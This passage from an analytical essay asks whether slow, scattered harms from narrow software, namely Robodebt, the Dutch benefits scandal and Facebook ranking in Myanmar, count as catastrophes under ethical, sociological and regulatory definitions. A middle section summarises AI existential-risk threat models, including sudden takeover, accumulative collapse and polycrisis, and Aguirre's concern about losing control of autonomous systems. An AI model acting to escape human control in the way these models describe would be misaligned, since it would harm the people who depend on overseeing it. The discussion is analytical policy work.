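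Scanlon himself has moved toward this middle position. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), a paper for a New York University colloquium, he says he was wrong to rule out adding across people altogether. He now thinks a single swimmer who objects to being left behind has to take into account the reasons of everyone on the other rock. One of those reasons balances his own, and the rest have nothing to balance them.

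Scanlon still thinks the station should free Jones, because the viewers' enjoyment isn't relevant to whether someone should relieve Jones's pain. The number of viewers would be relevant if the station were choosing when to do routine maintenance. Whether a harm counts therefore depends on the decision and on what people owe each other, as well as on how serious the harm is. Scanlon admits that he has no general account of relevance, or of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones.

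### Why false debts are easier than headaches

These philosophers mostly ask whom to help when it is impossible to help everyone, but deciding whether something was a catastrophe involves no competing claims to compare. A reasonable substitute is to compare the harm with death, serious injury, the loss of a home or livelihood, and other things people suffer in events that everybody calls catastrophes. Someone who allows only limited aggregation could then add up harms close to these in severity and ignore ten-minute delays.

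Many of the scattered victims of the benefits scandals suffered severe harm. A family that loses its home because of a false debt is about as badly off as one that loses it in a flood, and it may get less sympathy from its neighbors. Adding up such harms doesn't require accepting that enough headaches can outweigh a death.

A limited aggregator might exclude some victims from the total, though. Robodebt's average demand was about A$4,100, but some people faced much smaller ones and paid them without lasting damage. Nobody knows how many of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts suffered severely, but if one in 20 did, that would be more than 21,000 people.

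Comparing people one at a time doesn't help Robodebt's defenders either. The government collected about A$751 million, roughly A$30 for each person in Australia. The scheme was therefore like the transmitter room case if the station had chosen to leave Jones where he was, because millions of taxpayers received trivial benefits while a much smaller group suffered serious harm. On Scanlon's original theory, each badly harmed victim had a far stronger complaint than any taxpayer. It is hard to explain on that theory why 400,000 victims are worse than four. On his revised view, 400,000 are worse partly because more people have been wronged.

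Some claims about technology do need the stronger kind of adding. If a social media feed made 50 million people very slightly more hostile to their political opponents, and nothing else followed, the result could count as a catastrophe only on a view like Norcross's. Anyone who rejects that view would need to show that the small changes combined to do severe harm to somebody, as in the fishermen's case.

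### Does a disaster have to be sudden?

Sociologists who study disasters have argued about slow harm for decades. Charles Fritz's influential 1961 definition describes a disaster as an event "concentrated in time and space" that disrupts a society's essential functions. E. L. Quarantelli's 1998 collection *What Is a Disaster?* brought together competing definitions, but the contributors did not agree on one.

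Quarantelli preferred to limit the word to fairly sudden occasions. He would have classed droughts and famines as social problems, even if they killed more people than earthquakes. He reasoned that grouping them with earthquakes would make it harder for researchers to generalize about how people behave. After an earthquake, strangers dig through rubble together, new groups form within hours and organizations abandon their usual procedures, while during a long drought existing agencies mostly carry on with their routines.

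This is a good reason for sociologists of emergency response to study sudden events separately, but it does not show that slow events do less harm. Kenneth Hewitt, a geographer who contributed to the 1998 collection, had made a deeper criticism since the early 1980s, arguing that the field treated disasters as separate from ordinary life even though ordinary life largely determines who suffers in them. The poverty and bad construction that make a one-minute earthquake deadly may take 50 years to develop.

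The sociologist Kai Erikson distinguished acute disasters from chronic ones. *Everything in Its Path* (1976), his study of a West Virginia flood that killed 125 people when a coal company's dam failed, described a chronic disaster as one that gathers force slowly and gets around people's defenses instead of breaking through them. His main later example, in *A New Species of Trouble* (1994), was Grassy Narrows, an Ojibwa community in Ontario. An upstream paper mill had released mercury into the river through the 1960s. The contamination ended the fishing that many families depended on and left people afraid of their own food.

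Erikson suggested defining disasters by the damage they do, so that any event or condition that causes large-scale trauma would count. But long-term poverty would then count too, and so might a good deal of ordinary misfortune. The cause of the damage can also be hard to identify. At Grassy Narrows, the government had moved the community to a new site in 1963, and people were already struggling with the effects of the move when they learned about the mercury.

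Rob Nixon, a literary scholar, coined a stronger term, "slow violence", in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011). It means gradual destruction, spread over time and space, that people usually don't regard as violence. One of his main examples is the Niger Delta, where decades of oil spills and gas flares ruined the Ogoni people's farmland and fishing grounds. Nixon wanted to explain why such harm gets little attention from news media that depend on dramatic pictures.

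Nixon describes slow violence as happening out of sight, and the geographer Thom Davies asks who it is hidden from. Davies studied people living beside petrochemical plants in Louisiana, who could see and smell the pollution and had kept track of illness among their neighbors for years. In his account, they saw the harm but had little power to make others act. That fits Robodebt better than Nixon's description does, since victims described their false debts in newspapers within months.

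The historian Scott Gabriel Knowles argues that even events that look sudden are usually parts of longer processes. In his view, a flood is the moment when a process that began decades earlier becomes impossible to ignore. He uses "slow disaster" for the time scale on which levees decay, owners put off maintenance and survivors live with trauma. In a 2020 essay in the journal *Daedalus*, he applies the idea to climate change on the Korean Peninsula.

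Knowles's approach helps explain disasters but makes them harder to count. If a flood begins when a city first neglects its levees and ends when the last survivor recovers, two researchers could choose different starting points and get very different death tolls. Any record of harm from narrow systems has the same problem. Counting only sudden events leaves out a great deal, but counting slow ones requires deciding where each begins and ends.

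### Gradual catastrophes caused by AI

Writers on AI have a similar dispute. Most discussion of existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) concerns a sudden takeover by a very powerful system. The philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", explicitly excluding a combination of events that is bad only in total. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes this definition and contrasts it with what she calls accumulative risk.

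On her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's ability to recover, until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda, mass surveillance, insecure household devices and job losses have already weakened people's trust and the economy. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. A healthier society might have survived the attack, but in this one markets crash, governments cannot get people to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

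In this story the damage builds up slowly, but it becomes existential only with the sudden collapse at the end. Kasirzadeh's idea is therefore narrower than Nixon's slow violence, which needs no final event. She doesn't claim that all social harms from AI are existential, and the 2040 story is not a forecast.

She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She answers that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread fast, but weaker evidence that societies can't recover from them, since most economies were growing again within a couple of years.

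In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) breaks a related idea into three claims: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, these will interact to do much more harm than the sum of what each would do alone, and the result will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

Bales expects this mainly because some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with others. Disinformation can stop people from agreeing on what the problem is, for example, and inequality can shield the rich from harms they have the power to fix. Harms can also reinforce each other. If disinformation makes institutions work badly, unemployment may rise, which may alienate people and make them more likely to believe disinformation.

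Bales argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study. He says he has not shown it to be inevitable, or even more likely than not. He also notes that one harm can reduce others, since a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents other damage.

Under his formula, it would be a mistake to combine Robodebt, the Dutch scandal and Myanmar into one gradual AI catastrophe. They happened in different countries for largely separate reasons, and there is no evidence that any of them made the others worse, so their total harm is just the sum of the three.

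The third proposal is trajectory neglect. Li and colleagues argue that people underrate accumulative harms when safety assessments focus on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. For example, a tester who finds no unacceptable answer in a sample of chatbot conversations still doesn't know whether using the chatbot for a year is safe.

They also distinguish accumulation from a count of small failures. Repeating a claim can make it more believable, and details someone reveals for separate tasks can expose much more when a system combines them. Order matters too, since a request may be more persuasive once a person trusts the system.

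Li and colleagues claim that a harm shouldn't be taken less seriously just because it is less visible. Investigation could still show that a particular harm is small. They don't say that accumulative harms are as severe as existential ones, or that repeated use of AI is harmful in general, and they cite studies in which AI companions briefly reduced people's loneliness.

### Telling a slow catastrophe from a long-standing problem

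If slow harm can be catastrophic, almost any serious social problem might seem to qualify. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, far more than most disasters, but people usually treat them as a permanent problem. Four questions help to separate the two:

- **Common cause:** would removing one rule, product or decision have prevented most of the harm?
- **Change:** did the harm rise well above its earlier level?
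- **Feedback:** does harm already done make further harm more likely?
- **Irreversibility:** does much of the damage remain after the cause has gone?

The table applies them to three familiar problems and the three main cases. Some of the answers are debatable.

| Harm | Common cause | Change | Feedback | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease from asbestos | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Road deaths | No | Usually not | Little | Yes |
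| Persistent poverty | No | Usually not | Yes | Often |
| Robodebt | Yes, unlawful income averaging | Yes | Little | Partly |
| Dutch benefits scandal | Mostly, the strict recovery rule | Yes | Some | Partly |
| Violence against the Rohingya | Yes, the army's campaign | Yes | Probably | Yes, for the deaths |

Feedback is neither necessary nor sufficient for slow or scattered harms to add up to a catastrophe, though writers on accumulative risk emphasize it more than any other feature. Asbestos fibers killed huge numbers of people by staying in their lungs, without any feedback. Poverty has plenty of feedback, as when debt leads to illness and illness to more debt, but it still has no single cause or clear start. Feedback is mainly a reason to act early, before the harm sustains itself.

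Irreversibility doesn't separate the two groups either, since every road death is permanent, but it does make a harm worse. The Australian government refunded most of the money that Robodebt took, but nothing could undo the suicides, or the years that Dutch children spent in care.

A common cause and a change from what came before are the main reasons to count scattered harms together, especially when the question is what a technology has done. Australia had welfare debts, some of them mistaken, long before Robodebt. But under Robodebt, one method produced hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts in a few years, and they stopped when the government abandoned it. It would be unreasonable to treat those debts as ordinary administrative error.

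Scattered harms can share a cause that isn't an algorithm, such as the strict recovery rule in the Dutch scandal. The risk-scoring model may also have added some feedback, because a model that learns from past checks can send officials back to the groups they already suspect.

For Facebook, the answers depend on which harm is meant. The killings had a common cause, the army's campaign. Growing hatred of the Rohingya online is a better example of accumulative harm, since engagement-based ranking gave people a reason to post more of it. But hostility to the Rohingya was decades older than Facebook, and without a measure of how much the ranking added, it is hard to say how much of the hatred was new and how much had only moved online.

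## Which of the three cases counts under which definition?

The definitions that use the word "catastrophe" or "catastrophic" exclude Robodebt, the Dutch scandal and the violence in Myanmar, though not always for the same reasons. The definitions of disasters and serious incidents give mixed results.

Most of these definitions are newer than the events, and some apply only in one state or in the EU, so the verdicts below ignore dates and borders. The UN, EM-DAT, and Bostrom and Ćirković classify whole events, while the OECD, the EU's AI Act and California's law classify harm to which an AI system contributed. In the Netherlands and Myanmar, the event was much larger than the part anyone has traced to software, so it can count under one kind of definition and not the other.

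The EU Civil Protection Mechanism, through which European countries send each other emergency aid, has a looser definition than any of these. According to the *Disaster* entry in CIPedia, an online glossary, it covers any situation that has or may have a severe impact on people, the environment or property. All three cases fit this definition. The same entry gives a Council of Europe definition that covers only natural events, so none of the three cases fits it.

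### Robodebt

Under the UN's definition, disasters arise from hazardous events. UNDRR counts a human activity as a hazard if it may cause social and economic disruption, so an unlawful debt program can qualify. Robodebt also caused at least two of the four kinds of loss on the UN's list. The Royal Commission called it a costly failure "in both human and economic terms".

It is less clear that the scheme seriously disrupted a community or a society. Fewer than 2% of Australians had an unlawful debt. They were spread across the country, and schools, shops and hospitals carried on as usual. Welfare recipients might count as a community, since Perset and Aranda use the word for people who share either a characteristic or a place. But most recipients didn't know or rely on each other, so it is hard to say what it would mean for them to stop functioning as one.

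Robodebt could count under the UN's 2009 definition only if the affected "society" meant the victims, because the harm must exceed that society's ability to cope. The Australian government could easily afford about A$1.4 billion in refunds and settlements, but most victims couldn't get rid of the debts themselves and needed lawyers, judges and eventually a royal commission. UNDRR describes a small-scale disaster as one that affects only local communities and requires help from beyond them. Robodebt's victims also needed outside help, although they were not a local community.

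EM-DAT excludes the scheme more clearly, because officials chose income averaging on purpose, so it wasn't an accident.

Robodebt easily meets the OECD's standard for a serious AI incident if its software was AI. One death is enough, and RNZ reports at least three known suicides as a result of the scheme. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Robodebt's software estimated people's fortnightly income using a method its designers had already chosen. The AI Act's recitals explicitly exclude software of this kind, but the OECD's wording doesn't, so Robodebt fails the EU definition and is debatable under the OECD one.

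Without the EU exclusion, there would be a good case for counting Robodebt under the EU definition. The European Commission's draft guidance treats a serious psychological disease as serious harm to health if it impairs everyday functioning, so a death would not be required. The remaining difficulty would be that the draft describes incidents as unplanned, and the software mostly did what its owners wanted. But some of its errors, such as counting one job twice, were malfunctions on any reading.

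California's law excludes Robodebt because no frontier model was involved. Three other questions are closer:

- **Is an unlawful debt a loss of property?** China Daily (2025) converted the settlement's A$475 million to US$310.5 million. At that rate, the A$1.763 billion that the government demanded is about US$1.15 billion, above the law's threshold of US$1 billion, and the A$751 million it collected is about US$490 million. The California Legislature included intangible property, but a demand for money doesn't take anything from a person who never pays it. On the more natural reading, only the money collected was a loss, and Robodebt falls short.
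- **Was a four-year scheme a single incident?** One method produced all the debts, and they stopped when the government abandoned it. But the software calculated them separately, over years, for people with different employers and incomes. California's legislature also removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from its draft, and Robodebt is a very good example of a scheme.
- **Did the software do anything on the law's list of behaviors?** The list includes conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be theft by false pretense if a human did it. Robodebt took money on false grounds, often without any official reviewing the debt. But false pretense normally requires knowing that the claim is false, and a program that divides by 26 knows nothing.

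Robodebt falls far short of a global catastrophe on Bostrom and Ćirković's scale. They considered $10 billion in losses too small to qualify, and even the full amount Robodebt demanded was about a ninth of that.

### The Dutch scandal

The Dutch scandal is in much the same position as Robodebt under the UN's definition. It harmed fewer families, between 24,000 and 44,000 (the count is disputed), but often harmed each one far more. It also brought down a cabinet, although the government kept functioning. EM-DAT would exclude it because the tax authority reclaimed the benefits deliberately.

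The risk-scoring model is the clearest case of a serious incident under the EU's definition. It learned from data, so it counts as AI, and deciding who gets public benefits is one of the Act's high-risk uses. It scored every new application and used citizenship as an indicator for at least 31 months, so it could discriminate against any foreign applicant. Developers included the indicator on purpose, but the same could be true of one of the European Commission's examples of a reportable incident, a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region.

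The same discrimination makes the model a serious incident under the OECD's definition, though each country may decide what "serious" means. It probably wasn't an AI disaster, because the model selected at most about 8,400 applications and didn't set the size of any family's debt.

California's law excludes the Dutch case for the same reasons as Robodebt, but it is less clear whether the damage was large enough. If the average victim lost €30,000, the total would be €1.32 billion with 44,000 victims and €720 million with 24,000, so the dispute over the number of victims could determine whether the scandal passes the US$1 billion threshold. The model's share would fall short either way, since 8,400 families losing €30,000 each would have lost €252 million in total.

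The €12 billion budget for repair is a poor measure of the harm, but even that figure is not far above the $10 billion in losses that Bostrom and Ćirković considered too small to count as a global catastrophe.

### The violence in Myanmar

At least 10,000 people died and about 725,000 fled, so the campaign clearly disrupted a community. But it isn't a disaster in the UN's terms, because UNDRR's definition of a hazard excludes armed conflict and similar situations of social instability. EM-DAT also excludes conflict and violence. These exclusions may be sensible, since humanitarian law already covers wars, but they don't depend on how the deaths were spread over time or place.

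Under the AI definitions, the classification depends on what Facebook's ranking contributed. The OECD counts hate speech as a breach of fundamental rights, and the ranking very probably spread it further, so there was at least an AI incident. The incident was serious if the ranking spread the posts far enough, but nobody outside the company knows how much further they spread. It was an AI disaster if the extra exposure led to killing or expulsion.

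The EU's test for causation is a little easier to meet than it first appears, because the European Commission asks whether the harm "in its concrete form" would have occurred without the incident. The army would probably have carried out its campaign anyway, but a particular mob attack on a village might not have happened, though showing this would require evidence about that village. In its draft, the Commission also lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents and malfunctions. Facebook's failure to recognize hate speech in Burmese fits that description better than its ranking does, since the ranking was working as the company intended.

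The case would meet California's threshold of more than 50 deaths, and it might also meet the single-incident condition. One army began the campaign on one day and killed thousands of people within a month. A court could treat that as a single incident or as separate attacks on hundreds of villages. But the law excludes the case because Facebook's ranking wasn't a frontier model and didn't engage in any of the behaviors the law lists.

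The death toll is close to the number Bostrom and Ćirković give as too small to count, and about a thousandth of the number they would clearly count.

### The verdicts

| Definition | Robodebt | Dutch scandal | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Civil Protection Mechanism: disaster | Yes: severe impact on people | Yes: severe impact on people | Yes: severe impact on people |
| UN: disaster | Arguable: great losses, but perhaps no disrupted community | Arguable: same doubt | No: armed conflict is not a hazard |
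| EM-DAT: disaster | No: not an accident | No: not an accident | No: excludes conflict |
| OECD: AI incident | Arguable: may not be AI | Yes: the model discriminated | Yes: ranking very probably spread hate speech |
| OECD: serious AI incident | Arguable: serious enough, but may not be AI | Yes: serious breach of rights | Arguable: unknown how much ranking added |
| OECD: AI disaster | Arguable: doubts about both AI and disruption | No: the model's share was too small | Arguable: no proof that ranking led to killing |
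| EU AI Act: serious incident | No: excludes rules written by people | Yes: discrimination on a large scale | Arguable: causation, and ranking worked as intended |
| California and New York: catastrophic risk | No: not a frontier model, and probably not a single incident | No: same reasons, and the model's share was too small | No: not a frontier model, no listed behavior |
| Bostrom and Ćirković: global catastrophe | No: far too small | No: far too small | No: too few deaths |

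### Changing one condition at a time

Changing one condition at a time shows which ones matter. The condition on type of system here includes the UN's and EM-DAT's exclusions of certain causes and California's list of behaviors.

| Change | Robodebt | Dutch scandal | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the single-incident condition | No change | No change | No change |
| Count violations of rights under definitions that leave them out | No change | No change | No change |
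| Leave them out of definitions that count them | No change | OECD and EU serious incident: yes to arguable | OECD incident: yes to arguable |
| Ignore the type of system or cause | OECD incident and serious incident: arguable to yes; EU AI Act, EM-DAT and California: no to arguable | EM-DAT: no to arguable | UN and EM-DAT: no to yes; California: no to arguable |
| Lower the threshold for a disaster, so that serious losses are enough without disruption | UN: arguable to yes | UN: arguable to yes; OECD disaster: no to yes | No change |
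| Raise the threshold for a serious incident to more than 50 deaths | OECD: arguable to no | OECD and EU: yes to no | No change |

The condition on the type of system or cause changes more verdicts than any other condition. Dropping the single-incident condition changes none, which seems to be strong evidence that the definitions don't exclude these cases for being slow or scattered.

That result is misleading, because a case that fails two conditions will still fail if only one is removed. If California's law covered any kind of software and any kind of behavior, the single-incident condition would be the main obstacle for Robodebt. Without that condition too, only the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries would remain. Robodebt would meet it if about one in 8,500 of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts had become seriously ill because of them. The settlement that Beach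 approved has a category for psychiatric illness, so the proportion is very likely higher, though a court would still have to accept psychiatric illness as an injury.

The Dutch model would remain doubtful even after both changes, because it isn't clear that its own selections seriously injured 50 people or cost families US$1 billion. The Myanmar case would remain arguable, because nobody has shown that the ranking materially contributed to the deaths.

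Rights violations affect the classification mainly under definitions that already count them. Adding them to the UN's list of losses would not change how the benefit scandals are classified, because the scandals already involve enough loss. They fall short of the UN's definition only because they did not clearly disrupt a community.

Changing the death threshold affects which cases count only at some points. A threshold of one death would include Robodebt and the violence in Myanmar. Robodebt, with three known suicides, would not meet EM-DAT's threshold of ten. Restoring the threshold of more than 100 deaths that the California State Assembly considered would not affect any of the three cases. The violence in Myanmar would be large enough to count at any threshold up to about 10,000 deaths, but none of the three cases would meet a threshold far above that.

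### Is it diffuseness that excludes them?

Critics could object that the no-catastrophe claim holds only if people ignore slow, scattered or institutional damage. One test is to imagine that each victim suffered the same losses, but all in one place and at one time.

Robodebt had 433,000 victims, about as many people as lived in Canberra, Australia's capital. Whether the scheme meets the UN's definition of a disaster is arguable. The definition would very probably cover it if everyone in Canberra had received an unlawful demand for A$4,100 on the same morning and several people had killed themselves. Shops would lose customers, tenants would miss their rent all at once, and neighbors would be unable to help each other. The real scheme didn't do some of that harm, so a person can refuse to call Robodebt a disaster without ignoring its victims. But concentrating the demands in one city on one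 morning would change the classification without making the demands any larger.

The Dutch scandal's classification would change in the same way if all the families had lived in one town. The classification of the model's part in the scandal might not change, because nobody knows how many of those families the model wrongly selected.

Most of the harm in Myanmar happened within weeks in one part of one state, so concentrating it further wouldn't change how the case is classified, but better evidence would. Proof that the ranking led to even one death would make the case a serious incident under the OECD's definition, and probably under the EU's. Diffuseness is part of the reason this evidence is lacking, because the ranking worked through many small changes in what people saw over several years. But the difficulty of measuring the ranking's effect isn't evidence that it caused the harm.

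The charge is therefore false as a general statement. If a catastrophe requires about 10 million deaths, the claim holds even when every slow and scattered harm in the three cases is counted in full. Myanmar was sudden and deadly, and it is excluded either because it was a conflict or because the link between ranking and killing is missing. The UN and OECD definitions explicitly include slow disasters, but someone who uses them can still exclude the benefit scandals because no community stopped functioning.

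Institutional damage is harder to assess. In Australia, officials misled the Ombudsman, and in the Netherlands, the courts upheld an overly strict rule for years. Either could count as a serious disruption of how a society functions, which would strengthen the argument under the UN's definition. But no definition specifies how badly a court or watchdog has to fail, so including institutional damage wouldn't settle any of the arguable verdicts.

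Even when a definition includes slow harm, an incident monitor can miss that harm or split it up. The OECD's monitor finds incidents by searching news reports for AI-related terms, and it adds articles to an incident for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events, although a language model helps group similar ones. A scandal that unfolds over four years could therefore appear as dozens of modest entries, or not at all if reporters describe it as a welfare scandal and don't mention AI.

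A narrower version of the charge does hold for Robodebt. Suppose someone counts rule-based software as narrow AI, accepts psychiatric illness as a serious injury and uses a severity threshold like California's. They can then deny that Robodebt was a catastrophe only by treating it as hundreds of thousands of separate incidents. The charge doesn't hold for the Dutch model or Facebook's ranking, mainly because no one can trace much of the harm to the software.

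## Should the word be kept for sudden mass harm, and what would change if it were not?

Whether the three cases count as catastrophes depends heavily on the definition, so a single answer requires deciding which definition is best. Some people would reserve the word for events that kill or ruin huge numbers of people at once. Others would extend it to severe harm that affects people separately or over many years.

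### The case for a strict definition

A word becomes less informative as it covers more cases. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam described how his field had widened six concepts over several decades, including abuse, bullying and trauma. The concepts spread "horizontally" to new kinds of cases, as when researchers extended "bullying" from schoolchildren to adults at work. They also spread "vertically" to milder cases, as when some researchers stopped requiring bullying to be repeated. Haslam thought the change had some good effects because it drew attention to overlooked harm, but he warned that it could also lead people to see ordinary difficulties as injuries.

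"Catastrophe" could spread in the same way. Australia's Ombudsman wrote in 2025 that even a short suspension of benefits can be "catastrophic" for someone's ability to afford food and shelter (reported in Carney 2026, *Australian Social Services Scandals*). That may be a fair description of the effect on one person. But a government that uses the same word for a missed payment and a pandemic can't rely on it to decide what to prepare for first.

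People may also widen a concept without noticing. David Levari and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers to pick out the blue dots from a series that ranged from purple to blue. When blue dots became rarer, the volunteers began to call some purple ones blue. Similar shifts happened when volunteers judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. A society with few AI disasters might likewise start calling smaller failures catastrophes and believe that AI was as dangerous as ever.

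Another reason for a strict definition is that the most extreme risks need separate treatment. Parfit compared three outcomes, which were peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and humanity might still have a very long future. Bostrom has argued that trial and error can't work for such risks, since nobody would be left to learn from the error.

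The benefit scandals ended, and the institutions that remained could repair some of the damage through refunds and compensation. Human extinction would leave no institutions to do this.

This is a good reason to have a separate term for harm from which humanity can't recover, and researchers already use "existential catastrophe" for that. It is a weaker reason to restrict "catastrophe" itself. San Francisco recovered from the 1906 earthquake, and people still call the earthquake a catastrophe.

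Reversibility also has little to do with speed. A warehouse fire is sudden, but the owner can replace the building, whereas lead in drinking water can slowly and permanently damage a child's brain. A country can recover from a harm that some of its citizens can't, as the suicides linked to Robodebt show.

### The case for a wider definition

Sudden events already get more attention than their death tolls justify. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters and found that American television coverage made the US government more likely to send relief. By their estimate, to have the same chance of coverage, a food shortage had to kill roughly 40,000 people for every one killed by a volcano. Counting only sudden events as catastrophes would introduce a similar bias into the record people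 use to judge a technology.

Harm to people with little power is also easy to leave uncounted. Carney, who ruled against some of the Robodebt debts as a tribunal member, calculates that only about 400 of 794,000 debts, or one in 2,000, reached the tribunal. Anyone who judged the scheme by its appeals would have thought it had hardly any problems. People find out about a train crash even if none of the victims files a complaint.

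Finally, someone can defend any conclusion by choosing a definition after the fact. Suppose a person claims that no narrow system has caused a catastrophe. They respond to Robodebt by saying that a catastrophe has to be sudden, to the 2010 flash crash by adding that it has to kill people, and to the Boeing 737 Max by adding that it has to kill more than a few hundred. Each condition may be reasonable, but adding one to exclude each new case makes the claim impossible to refute.

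The Boeing example shows that requiring harm to be sudden does not exclude every case involving a narrow algorithmic system. In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 Max airliners crashed and killed 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a sensor. MCAS performed one task by fixed rules, and each crash was a single incident that killed more than 50 people. To exclude these crashes, a definition would need a much higher death threshold or would have to leave out software that follows fixed rules.

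Defenders of a strict definition can answer that victims need recognition and money more than a particular word. Robodebt led to a royal commission and the Dutch scandal led the cabinet to resign, although nobody first had to classify either as a catastrophe. Defenders can also point out that critics, too, may choose a definition after the fact so that they can say AI has already caused a catastrophe. Bostrom and Ćirković, at least, did not tailor their scale to these cases, since they published it in 2008, seven years before Robodebt began.

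Supporters of a wider definition can answer the worry about concept creep with Haslam's own distinction between horizontal and vertical expansion. Counting severe but scattered harm extends the word horizontally, to a new pattern of harm, without extending it vertically, to milder harm. A definition that required severe harm to each victim would still exclude the error Carney describes in how Centrelink assigned earnings to benefit periods. Nobody detected that error between 2004 and 2020, and its harm was slow and scattered, but it could make each fortnightly payment slightly too high or too low, which is not severe harm.

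This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but severity would need a clear threshold.

### Is the dispute only about a word?

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a test for whether people disagree about anything besides a word. They stop using the word and look for a disagreement they can state without it. If they find one that was part of the original dispute, the dispute wasn't merely verbal.

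An example from William James shows how this works. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to stay on the opposite side. People disagree about whether the man goes around the squirrel. If they stop saying "go around", they have nothing left to argue about, because they agree that he passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel and that he never passes from its front to its back.

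Suppose two people who disagree about Robodebt give up "catastrophe", "disaster" and similar words. They can agree that the government unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people, that at least three people killed themselves, and that humanity was never in danger. But they may still disagree about three things:

1. whether severe harms to separate people add up to something much worse than any one of them;
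2. how much effort governments should divert from rare, extreme risks to harm that is already happening;
3. whether the absence of sudden mass death is good evidence that a kind of software is safe enough to leave alone.

The dispute is therefore only partly about the word. Dropping it is most useful for the third question, because a defender of narrow systems must then say which harms those systems have not caused. "Narrow software has never killed ten million people, so it is safe enough to leave alone" is much less persuasive than the same argument with "caused a catastrophe" in place of "killed ten million people".

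Chalmers accepts that verbal disputes can matter in practice. Whether an act counts as torture may be partly a question about a word, but the answer can change how people respond to the act. The word "catastrophic" matters in practice in California and New York, where some of AI developers' duties depend on it. The EU's duties for narrow systems depend instead on whether a use is high-risk, so regulators there don't have to decide what counts as a catastrophe.

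### What follows for a safe harbor?

If even one of the cases counts as a catastrophe caused by a narrow system, the no-catastrophe claim is false, and nobody can use it to defend a safe harbor. But that wouldn't show that a prohibition should cover narrow systems. Aguirre's main reason for prohibiting systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence is that people could lose control of them, and this didn't happen in any of the three cases. The Australian government was able to end income averaging when it decided to. The Dutch tax authority stopped using its citizenship indicator in 2018, and Facebook was able to revise its ranking. The people in charge controlled the software but for years failed to use that control to prevent harm.

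Aguirre's idea of control in *Keep The Future Human* requires more than an off-switch, though. People have to stay closely involved and not delegate key decisions to the AI. Any autonomous system also needs a guarantee that limits what it can do, expressed as a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Robodebt would have failed both conditions, because software decided that people owed money and nobody had a credible figure for how often it was wrong.

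Yet Aguirre's tiers would hardly have affected Robodebt. Even if he counted its software as AI, it would probably belong in tier 0, which has no requirements. The tiers mainly measure what software can do, whereas Robodebt was dangerous because of what the government used the software for. Aguirre proposes dealing with inappropriate automation by applying and extending existing law, so a country that adopted only his prohibition would be no better protected against another Robodebt.

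If a strict definition is right and none of the cases counts as a catastrophe, the claim that narrow systems have caused no catastrophes may be true, but the false debts and lost homes are just as bad. Governments also regulate to prevent smaller harms, as when cities inspect restaurant kitchens. The absence of catastrophes could at most support exempting narrow systems from a ban meant to prevent catastrophes, not from rules about accuracy, appeals and compensation.

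### Resilience instead of prohibition

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, prefer to avoid prohibition even for catastrophic risks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they argue for resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage and recover from it. They think drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty about AI a major policy goal.

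Narayanan and Kapoor still support regulating particular uses of AI, and write that governments "can and must" do so when AI enters new high-stakes areas. Their example is the flash crash, after which regulators introduced new circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too far. A benefits agency could similarly stop issuing new debts automatically whenever a random check finds too many mistakes.

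Their account is less reassuring about simple software. They expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, partly because complex models are hard to test. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in the developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

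Such failures may make hospitals more cautious about complex models, but Robodebt's formula was simple, and the scheme grew quickly. Resilience also depends on institutions that notice harm and act on it. In Australia and the Netherlands, the responsible institutions failed to do so for years.

### Rules aimed at diffuse harm in late 2026

Several laws and proposals address slow or scattered harm without requiring anyone to call it a catastrophe.

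| Rule | What it involves | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk duties | Risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for uses such as public benefits | Delayed until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly risk assessments by very large platforms, covering their recommender systems | In effect for the largest platforms since 2023 |
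| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for certain harms from defective software, without proof of fault | Covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026 |
| Australia: privacy transparency duty | Descriptions of automated decisions in privacy policies | Starts December 10, 2026 |
| Australia: framework for federal agencies | Rules for automated decisions, with details still to come | Promised in July 2026 |
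| Australia: private member's bill | Transparency, human oversight and rights of review | Introduced September 7, 2026 |

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties fit the Dutch model well. Developers have to examine their data for bias, and the officials who use a system must be able to understand its output and override it. Public agencies have to assess the effects on people's rights before using a system. But these duties are among the delayed rules, and they would not cover rule-based software like Robodebt's.

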